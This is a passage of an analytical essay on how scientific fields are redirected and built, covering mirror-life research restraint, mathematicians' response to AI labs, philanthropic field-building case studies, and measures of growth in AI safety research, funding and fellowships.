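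Nobody could build a mirror bacterium at the time, and the signatories thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward one and stopped. Their involvement, like Cohen and Boyer's, made the warning hard to dismiss as an attack by outsiders.

Only a few groups have the skills to try to make a mirror organism, and they would need a patient sponsor. A group that succeeded would gain mainly scientific prestige. Most of the practical benefits, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, come from individual mirror molecules, which the signatories did not ask anyone to stop making.

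This means researchers lose little by holding back, but they still disagree about how far toward a mirror cell they may go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be one of the main steps toward a mirror cell. Scientists will lose more by stopping as the useful work gets closer to the dangerous work.

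In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the US government barred federal funding for research likely to create harmful mirror organisms. The ban's direct effect on the amount of research must be close to zero, because hardly anyone was trying to build a mirror cell. Any benefit will come from preventing attempts in the 2030s, and no evaluator will be able to count those.

### The Fields medallists and AI

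In all three cases, scientists were asking their own colleagues to hold back. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, tried to influence companies instead. On 11 September 2026, they published a declaration, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that AI companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem had been a reliable sign of new understanding when people did it, but that a company can now get the solution without the understanding.

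The declaration came out in the same week that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It followed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a call for action that the International Mathematical Union had endorsed in June. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration.

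Mathematicians' own prizes probably helped cause this. A company that wants to impress the public will choose problems that mathematicians have already made famous, and a list of seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, is an obvious place to look.

The declaration quickly gained support, with more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argued that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He wrote that mathematicians already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that a community can work out what an AI system's proof means in the same way. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his point about long proofs is correct.

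The signatories did not ask the companies to do anything specific and had no way to punish them, but OpenAI still responded within ten days. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they chose to set up an independent group of nine instead, as AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) confirms that OpenAI's reaction to the declaration originally prompted the group's creation. Hairer, who signed the declaration and sits on the group, admits that the companies can ignore its advice. In a comment on his post, Jerome Buzzi added that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared about those standards.

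On 29 September, the group made its main request in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If companies continued anyway, the paper asked them to release results promptly, state how many similar problems the model had failed to solve, have computers check the proofs where possible, and fund, through existing non-profits, the work of understanding the proofs.

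OpenAI does not seem to have accepted the main request. On 21 September, the company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that one internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October, it released more than 700 files at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called this "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. That criticism is partly unfair, because the advisory group had also asked companies to publish their existing results as soon as possible.

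The smaller requests show better signs of having had an effect. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a non-profit that funds mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this, and Anthropic is also a partner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The announcement came 16 days after the advisory group's request, and the money comes through the kind of institution the group had asked for. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links the pledge to the protests. This is plausible, but such partnerships usually take longer than 16 days to negotiate.

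OpenAI also held back one later result until a computer had checked the proof. The advisory group then complained about the delay, saying that the check was finished and that there was "no scientific reason" to wait any longer (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 27 October 2026).

The companies have changed some of the ways they publish and have paid some money, but there is no sign that they have changed their aims. Mathematicians could withhold praise and cooperation, but a company that solves a famous problem gets publicity with or without their approval. The companies may even redirect mathematics more than the medallists redirected AI, if mathematicians spend the next few years working through hundreds of AI proofs, partly with the companies' money.

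Mathematicians have more control over their own rewards. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians who met in late October recommended that academic incentives change as the value of different kinds of work changes. They wanted more credit for large collaborations and for adapting the profession to AI, and urged departments to start changing their hiring and reviews immediately. A young mathematician who could get a job by explaining a proof that nobody understands would have a good reason to explain it. The recommendations are about six weeks old, too recent to have measurably affected hiring.

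## Philanthropic field-building

In *field-building*, a funder pays to create a lasting research community around a topic. Young researchers hesitate to enter a topic if no department will hire them to work on it. Mathematicians can change this by revising their hiring rules, but a philanthropist can also pay for the jobs directly. Fellowships bring in students, and workshops introduce them to the few people already working on the topic. Professorships and research centres then give them careers, and grants pay for their projects.

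Funding students who haven't specialised yet is in some ways easier than converting established researchers, because the students have no laboratory to refit and no reputation in another subject to lose. But the funder has to be patient, since someone who starts a doctorate today may not lead a research group for ten years. Teachers for the first students also have to come from other fields. And if a funder pays for fifty fellowships but nobody creates permanent posts, most of the fellows will eventually leave for other topics.

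### The Open Philanthropy case studies

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how young fields grow. Open Philanthropy, the large American funder that published it, wanted lessons for its support of research on risks from advanced AI, so Muehlhauser favoured fields that had once resembled AI risk research. He also favoured fields with good written histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly. For example, he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

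He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

Foundations and other early funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one, and bioethicists had already written the textbook for them to use.

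But heart transplants and research scandals had already created a demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association had declined to provide it. In *Before Bioethics* (2013), a history that Muehlhauser draws on, Robert Baker points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities. This comparison is informal, but it suggests that the same money would have achieved much less in Europe. Muehlhauser's impression is that the American field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he admits this is hard to know.

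Large funders mattered less in American environmentalism. Foundations gave early money to nearly every environmental organisation founded in the 1960s and early 1970s, but they played almost no part in the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970. Free-market economics had large funders, but Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for its success may be that its policies benefited businesses and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. The same strategy probably wouldn't work as well for a topic that doesn't enrich anyone.

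### How long a field takes to become self-sustaining

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment asked when a research field that aims to develop a technology becomes *self-sustaining*, meaning it can attract money and people without relying on one small group. They studied ten fields, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines, and judged that eight had become self-sustaining. For each field, they recorded which of 29 factors, such as a working network of researchers or an early prototype, were present each year.

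The eight fields that became self-sustaining took a median of 18 years to do so, counting from the first deliberate work on the technology. Genetic circuits took 5 years and lab-grown meat took 63. Including the two fields that had not become self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years raises the median to 22.5 years.

Steady funding was not enough for a field to succeed. Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each field received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. All eight successful fields had such funding before they became self-sustaining, some for more than ten years. The two unsuccessful fields also had it for a decade or more, but unlike the rest, they had no early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. With only two failures, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

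The histories also show how differently fields can develop. Ned Seeman worked on building structures from DNA for about 20 years before the tools were good enough to attract many other groups. Quantum computing was a niche subject until 1994, when Peter Shor discovered an algorithm with implications for national security. Two years later the US government was calling for research proposals. A philanthropist could have supported Seeman through the slow years, but field-building can't determine when a discovery like Shor's will happen.

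The data are rough because Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly searching Wikipedia and the web. The same person judged which factors were present and when the field became self-sustaining, so they may have favored a year when several factors had just appeared. Snodin recommends treating the results as facts about these ten fields before applying them to any others.

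### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation turned to field-building when it could no longer afford to influence the whole of science. Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) reports that Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments, mostly at a few major institutions. The trustees preferred such grants because they feared that choosing research projects would look like dictating to scientists. But by the mid-1920s American universities had grown too large for the foundation's money to have such broad influence, and it had to narrow its focus.

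Warren Weaver, who became head of the natural sciences division in 1932, chose to fund the application of physics and chemistry to biology. Previous officers had let universities and committees divide up the money. Even between 1929 and 1932, only $368,000 of the division's $11.9 million went to individual research grants. Weaver selected projects according to a plan and looked for scientists to carry them out, much as DARPA's programme managers did later. He funded new techniques such as X-ray crystallography, which reveals the structure of molecules, and ultracentrifugation, which separates them.

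The programme ran from 1933 to 1951. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver's staff sought out researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. Its grants supported researchers including Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Rockefeller thus relied partly on redirecting established researchers, who could bring their existing techniques with them, which presumably made the move easier.

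Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology". He coined "molecular biology" in 1938 for work the foundation was already supporting, so a search for that name would miss the programme's first five years. By the 1950s governments and companies were funding the field on a larger scale, and Weaver moved the foundation's attention to agriculture.

Historians disagree about how much credit the Rockefeller Foundation deserves for molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, claims in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* that Rockefeller rooted the field "almost singlehandedly". The historian Pnina Abir-Am had challenged a milder version of this view in 1982. She argued that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, which she called the "colonisation" of biology by physics, but did not thereby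 create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, after the Second World War had transformed science funding.

Four historians replied in print to Abir-Am, as García Deister (2011) recounts in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular*. One of them, Edward Yoxen, thought the foundation had organised grants around problems it defined in molecular terms, and had thereby changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. Lily Kay, who wrote a history of the field centred on Caltech, also considered the foundation important because it supported work on fundamental problems of life. In a later book, Kohler argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

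García Deister agrees with Abir-Am and goes further. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published a model of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Historians often present it as the solution to one of the fundamental problems that Rockefeller had identified decades earlier. García Deister thinks this makes the history look much more planned than it was.

Abir-Am's caution seems justified. Rockefeller clearly helped biologists adopt new instruments in the 1930s. But a foundation that funds many of the best scientists in several countries will have supported some of the people behind almost any later breakthrough, whether or not they needed its money.

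### The Olin Foundation and law and economics

The law and economics movement applies economic reasoning to legal questions, such as how much a company should have to spend to prevent an accident. In the 1950s and 1960s it was a niche subject at the University of Chicago and Yale. By the late 1980s it was an established part of American legal education. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema, 2026) attributes much of this change to one law professor, Henry Manne.

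ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law & Economics* (2025) describes Manne's earlier attempt to bring economists and legal scholars together, which failed but laid foundations for his later success. In 1971 he started a summer school in economics for law professors. He added a research centre in 1974 and a course for federal judges in 1976.

Law professors could also use what they learned almost immediately. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that he got tenure by pointing out, in an analysis of bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Few scientists who change topics can expect such quick rewards.

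The John M. Olin Foundation, set up by an industrialist who favoured free markets, became by far the largest funder of the law and economics movement. It spent more than $68 million on the movement from 1977 to 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. The money paid for scholars, students, conferences and research centres. Olin concentrated on the most prestigious law schools because it expected the others to copy them. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes or centres opened at eight schools, including Stanford and Columbia. Harvard Law School (2003) announced a final $10 million from Olin, the largest foundation grant in the school's history.

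Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* calls it "highly doubtful" that law and economics scholarship would have taken root as it did without the Olin Foundation. The timing of the money makes this less certain. Olin and other conservative foundations are known to have given the field $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, or about $0.9 million a year, while Olin alone averaged about $2.7 million a year over 25 years. Much of Olin's money therefore seems to have arrived after the field was established, and the smaller early grants may have mattered more.

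Gindis and Medema also point to outside conditions. Many law schools wanted to add social science to their teaching, and a rival movement that applied sociology to law had not become well established. Manne and his funders offered something law schools already wanted, as the early bioethicists had for hospitals and courts.

Some of Olin's money may have changed very little. A former Olin fellow at Yale recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics* that the law school gave financial aid only for need. Olin's money therefore replaced aid that Yale would have paid anyway, and fellows had almost no special duties or training. In 2000 Olin's staff noted proudly that 61 former fellows were professors at American law schools, but Yale law students who want to become professors often succeed without a fellowship. This is one person's memory, and the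 writer thinks that Olin's support for faculty research did matter.

Olin also lost some control over the field's ideas. The field became more mathematical, and moderate liberals became more prominent than the free-market scholars Olin preferred.

### What economics training did to judges

The best estimate of what any of this training achieved comes from *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), a study of the two-week judges' course. The course trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999, including appointees of both parties. The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the organisers paid for a beachside hotel.

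Ash and colleagues compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Simply comparing judges who attended with judges who didn't would mislead, because the two groups differed before the course. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should not have received unusual cases. The organisers admitted judges in order of application, and the course was oversubscribed for roughly its first decade, so the year a judge attended depended partly on the queue.

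| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16–17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving this way |
| Prison sentences for people convicted of crimes | Up by about 6 percentage points | The effect is clear only for the first few years |

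The results for language and agency votes also depend on giving each judge equal weight in each year. Both lose statistical significance if the busiest courts and years count for more. In an earlier version of the study, Ash and colleagues also reported more lenient antitrust rulings, but their later analysis of about 100 antitrust cases gave mostly inconclusive estimates.

Ash and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that the course raised a trained judge's share of conservative votes on economic cases by 5 percentage points. About 40 percent of appeal court judges had attended, so the course would have raised conservative voting by 2 points overall, a tenth of the 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

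Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for the course, and the study doesn't separate Olin's contribution from the rest. It also measures how judges decided the cases they received, whereas a field-builder wants to know which questions scholars choose to study. An equivalent study of the law professors at Manne's summer school would be more useful, but nobody seems to have done one.

### Geriatrics

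The John A. Hartford Foundation, another American funder, spent over six times as much on geriatrics, the medical care of older people, as Olin spent on law and economics. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million over about 30 years. When the grants began, geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but the field was small relative to the ageing baby-boom generation. The foundation trained doctors, nurses and social workers, set up research centres and helped write courses. It also worked to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject.

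Muehlhauser judged that the strategy basically "worked", and he had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford. But he relied mainly on a conversation with Norman Volk, who had chaired the foundation, and also used its annual report, so his sources were unlikely to be very critical.

Geriatrics has remained a small specialty. The US had roughly 10,000 certified geriatricians in 2000 and only a little over 7,000 in the early 2020s, although the number of Americans over 65 had grown by more than half. Pay is probably an important reason. Geriatricians train for longer than general internists but often earn less, partly because most of their patients have Medicare, the public insurance for older people, which usually pays doctors less than private insurers do. A foundation can fund a fellowship, but it can't make up the income a doctor loses over the next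 thirty years by choosing geriatrics over cardiology.

The specialty might have been even smaller without Hartford. The number of specialists is also an incomplete measure, because Hartford wanted ordinary doctors and nurses to know more about older patients, and the exam questions may have helped with that. But Hartford was much less successful at giving people careers in a new specialty than the funders of law and economics were, and the amount of money can't explain the difference.

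### How nanotechnology changed its meaning

The first advocates of nanotechnology got almost nothing from the field's growth. From the mid-1980s, Eric Drexler and a small group of supporters promoted *molecular nanotechnology*, in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. In 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and in 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law to support it. Federal spending under the initiative rose from less than $500 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion in 2010.

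The initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology. Some of this was surely relabelled chemistry, but the large budget and better instruments for studying atoms also led to new work. A count of nanotechnology grants would suggest that Drexler's field was growing rapidly, even though its original programme was receiving very little funding.

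Muehlhauser suggests that the early advocates made enemies of the scientists they most needed to recruit. They wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of mainstream chemistry. He found the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to one cryonicist, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out.

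Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this hostility mattered, and rightly so, because many chemists thought Drexler's machines could not work, and politeness would not have changed their minds. Still, once a philanthropist has helped to make a term popular, a much larger funder can use it for something else. Private donors sustained molecular nanotechnology, but the federal government had far more influence over what "nanotechnology" came to mean.

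### Forgotten failures and late funders

People write histories of fields that succeeded. Muehlhauser found many of his candidates in a reference work on American philanthropy and preferred those with good sources. Snodin and Kinniment struggled to find information on fields that had made some progress and then faded. Drexler's programme appears as a failure in both studies, so they are less independent than they seem. The other failures they cover are cryonics and a plan to reverse ageing, also very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists distrusted. Neither study includes an ordinary field that a foundation supported for ten years and that everyone has since forgotten. These cases therefore can't show how often the usual methods work, though it may well be often.

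Some failures survive in the records of movements that later did well. Before 1980, conservative donors in the US spent millions of dollars on regional law firms that won few important cases. The lawyer Michael Horowitz criticised this strategy in a 1980 report, and over the next decade or so several foundations moved their money to new organisations, which did better. If the whole movement had collapsed, few historians would have read the report.

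Funders also tend to join a field late. Hartford chose a specialty that already had its own journals, and Olin's wave of new programmes began 15 years after Manne's first summer school. If a field takes 18 years to become self-sustaining and a foundation joins in year 12, it will see the field succeed six years later even if its money made no difference. Foundations look for promising topics, as prize committees do, so they will often choose fields that were about to grow anyway.

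Late money can still be useful, because a field that has just become respectable may need help to spread. Olin's centres at famous law schools, for example, put pressure on other schools to offer the subject. But a late funder should take credit only for the field's faster or wider growth.

### What a good evaluation would compare

A better study would start from a list of young fields made before anyone knew which would succeed. A foundation's records could supply one, if they include the fields it considered and rejected. An evaluator could match each funded field with rejected ones of similar age, size and recent growth, as Jin and colleagues did for prizewinning topics, and follow them all for about 20 years. This would be much better than studying only the fields that succeeded, although matching would not account for everything the foundation's staff knew when they chose.

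The evaluator would need to read samples of the research, because the nanotechnology case shows that a field's name can reveal little about the work done under it. They would also need to check whether neighbouring topics lost people, whether other funders withdrew money, as Yale seems to have done, and whether the field survived after the foundation left.

The natural way to estimate a single programme's effect is to compare its participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Manne ran an Olin-funded scheme that put 33 economics students through law school, and 16 of them got academic posts. Suppose a third of similar applicants who missed out became academics anyway. Then 11 of the 33 students would have done so without the scheme, and it would have added only 5 academics. Each would have cost about three times as much as if the scheme were credited with all 16.

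Oversubscribed courses allow an even better test. A funder could draw lots among qualified applicants, or admit them in order of application, as Manne did with the judges. This takes almost no effort at the time, but someone has to keep the names of rejected applicants and find out ten years later what they are working on. By then the foundation may have moved on to another cause, as Rockefeller did when it left molecular biology for agriculture.

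## What has moved researchers into AI safety so far

Philanthropists have been paying to build a field of AI safety research since about 2015. *Safety research* is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect or limit harm from them. *Capability research* is meant to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to use. Safety research has grown quickly by every available measure. But ChatGPT came out partway through that growth, and AI companies were hiring safety researchers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of it the philanthropists caused.

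### Counting the papers

The best recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract as safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
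| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over this period, so the rise in safety's share of papers is better evidence of redirection than the hundredfold rise in the number of safety papers. The classifier applied the same definition to every year, which makes the count less sensitive to changes in which keywords are popular, but its results still depended on how authors described their work. A paper on making a language model forget certain facts could be classified as privacy or safety research, depending on its abstract.

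Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 of the 2,328 papers, followed by training models toward desired behaviour (457), resistance to adversarial attacks (298) and *red-teaming*, or attacking a model to find out how it fails (286). Some of the topics that matter most to specialist safety groups had few papers. Only nine were on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a system that is working against its users. These groups often publish reports and blog posts instead, so the count is a better measure of how far mainstream AI researchers have taken up safety than of all the work safety researchers do.

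*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number grew by 312 percent, but safety articles still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The conference count is far smaller, at 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023, or 0.9 percent of accepted papers.

ETO covers hundreds of millions of articles rather than three conferences, which explains most of the gap in numbers. The gap in shares probably has more to do with definitions. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* says the field has no authoritative journal or agreed boundaries, so ETO wrote its own very broad definition and trained a model to find articles that fit.

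The company rankings in ETO's *AI safety* tables show how broad that category is. The German engineering company Robert Bosch ranked eighth, with 93 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have well-known safety teams, are not in the top ten. At the three conferences, by contrast, OpenAI researchers contributed to 74 safety papers and Anthropic researchers to 51.

ETO's share is also rising, though less steeply. The same tables list 11,829 safety articles by American authors, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 percent of AI research over the same years. That puts all AI research at about 2 million articles, and safety's share at a little under 3 percent. Safety therefore makes up 3 percent or 8 percent of AI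 research, depending on the definition, years and venues used.

### Counting the people

Headcounts of the field are rough estimates. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese guessed how many safety staff each organisation had after looking at its website, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications. He put Google DeepMind's technical safety staff at 30, but a reader replied that the true number was above 40. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for past years. If that pattern continues, the 2025 figure may be too low by a third to a half. The growth rate of 21 percent a year is also unreliable, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had been its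 current size since it was founded, which inflates the early numbers and understates growth.

Even so, many safety papers probably have authors who work outside dedicated safety organisations. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of technical safety staff doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold. Safety staff may have become more productive or started submitting more of their work, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

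The conference data support the same conclusion. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure from 16 to about 17 percent. More than four fifths of the 2026 safety papers therefore came from people with no visible connection to the organisations that set out to build the field.

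### The grants

The first large push came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave about $7 million to 37 projects on making AI safe and beneficial. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. The grants averaged about $190,000, usually spread over two or three years. Myers estimated that a biomedical scientist needs about $1 million a year to make even a small change of direction. Computer scientists have less equipment to replace, so they may switch for less, but grants of this size probably went mostly to people already interested.

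Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also started funding the field in 2015 and has been its main funder since. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organisation's early money went mostly to training and new research centres because there were few researchers to fund. By early 2025 its staff thought that a shortage of money and people, rather than of ideas, was holding back technical research. They issued a call for proposals and made more than 200 grants for technical safety in 2025, worth $157 million in total, up from $46 million in 2024.

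Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives larger totals because they include security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025.

Governments have spent less. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to fund research on systems with mathematical or empirical guarantees of safety. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the money. Many robotics researchers already worked on such guarantees, so they could apply without changing topic.

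The UK government's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The fund later grew to £27 million, and its first round supported 60 projects. The fund was partly meant to bring researchers into AI safety from subjects such as mathematics and economics. The projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to know whether the researchers will stay.

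The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the newest big funder. *AI safety funder bulletin* expects it to give about $250 million to the field in 2026, but this is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Its programme on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so much of the money may not go to safety research. The foundation's wealth also depends on the commercial success of OpenAI, whose technology it is trying to make safe.

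| Push | Started | Money | What is known about the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute grants | 2015 | $7 million | 37 projects |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety only | 2015 | $157 million in 2025 | More than 200 grants that year |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million | No published evaluation of topic changes |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | £27 million | 60 projects in the first round |
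| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | Perhaps $250 million a year | Too early |

The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s estimates for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and several of the largest grants cover more than one year. For example, Coefficient Giving committed over $70 million for two years to Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68 million for three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

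Funding is growing much faster than the number of people who can use it. If the field's staff grew by a quarter in 2026 while donations more than tripled, the money available per person would rise to about 2.6 times its previous level. Coefficient Giving says it has encouraged organisations to budget for more computing and for higher salaries to compete for staff. More computing can make researchers more productive, but higher salaries may partly move the same people between employers. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, so the grant will redirect researchers only through the people he hires.

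A smaller grant has a better chance of bringing in new researchers. Coefficient Giving gave Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The studies of prizes and of researchers' deaths suggest that a respected insider can make a topic attractive in a way that money alone can't. The funder approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, so it relied more on Tsimerman's reputation than on a detailed plan.

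### Where the trainees go

Training programmes try to attract people at the start of their careers. The best known is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers for a few months. In 2019, Open Philanthropy first funded the project that became MATS, with a grant of $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows. By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places, according to MATS.

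MATS fellows are mostly new researchers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48 percent of the 63 fellows it covers were still studying for a degree and only 10 percent already had a doctorate. NIH's targeted grants, by contrast, mainly attracted established researchers.

Most MATS alumni seem to stay in the field. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, an announcement for applicants, says that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. MATS later gave a figure of 75 percent for those who graduated before 2026. Recent graduates may still be looking for jobs, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean retention is falling.

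Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* also found that about 80 percent stayed in AI safety, based on 647 profiles from nine fellowships. Clay judged who was working in AI safety quickly and without a formal definition, and included only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field may be less likely to do. About 30 alumni were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. More than a fifth had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the alumni of every programme would count many people more than once.

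These figures don't show where people would have gone otherwise. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, and people who compete that hard for a place might well have found another way into AI safety. Suppose 80 percent of 120 fellows end up working on safety, but 60 percent of similar applicants who were turned away do too. The programme would then have added 24 safety researchers, not 96.

In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey of the programme's alumni, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. "Possibly" is a weak claim, fewer than half of the alumni responded, and people find it hard to judge what they would have done otherwise. The survey is still some evidence that MATS helped its fellows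 produce particular papers, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would have entered the field without the programme.

None of the main programmes seems to have published a comparison of its participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, although this would be fairly easy. MATS sent about 600 of its summer 2026 applicants to a final stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted, so it already has the names it needs. One cohort is probably too small to give a clear answer, but several programmes could combine their data.

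Programme staff have some reasonable objections to evaluating their fellowships. They expect a few exceptional fellows to do most of the good, and comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would miss them. But exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Staff worry too that evaluation would slow their work when AI is advancing so quickly. That would be a good argument against assigning places by lottery, but not against looking up what happened to past applicants.

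Even if a programme brings someone into the field, it may not increase the amount of research done. If a safety organisation has one vacancy and several equally good candidates, training another only changes who gets the job. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, trainees do add something, but the people in short supply may be experienced leaders, whom a three-month fellowship can't produce.

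### ChatGPT and other causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people were using a system that could give bad medical advice or be prompted to ignore its instructions, and the safety of language models became a practical problem. Open letters in March and May 2023, signed by many leading AI researchers, made the larger risks more respectable to discuss.

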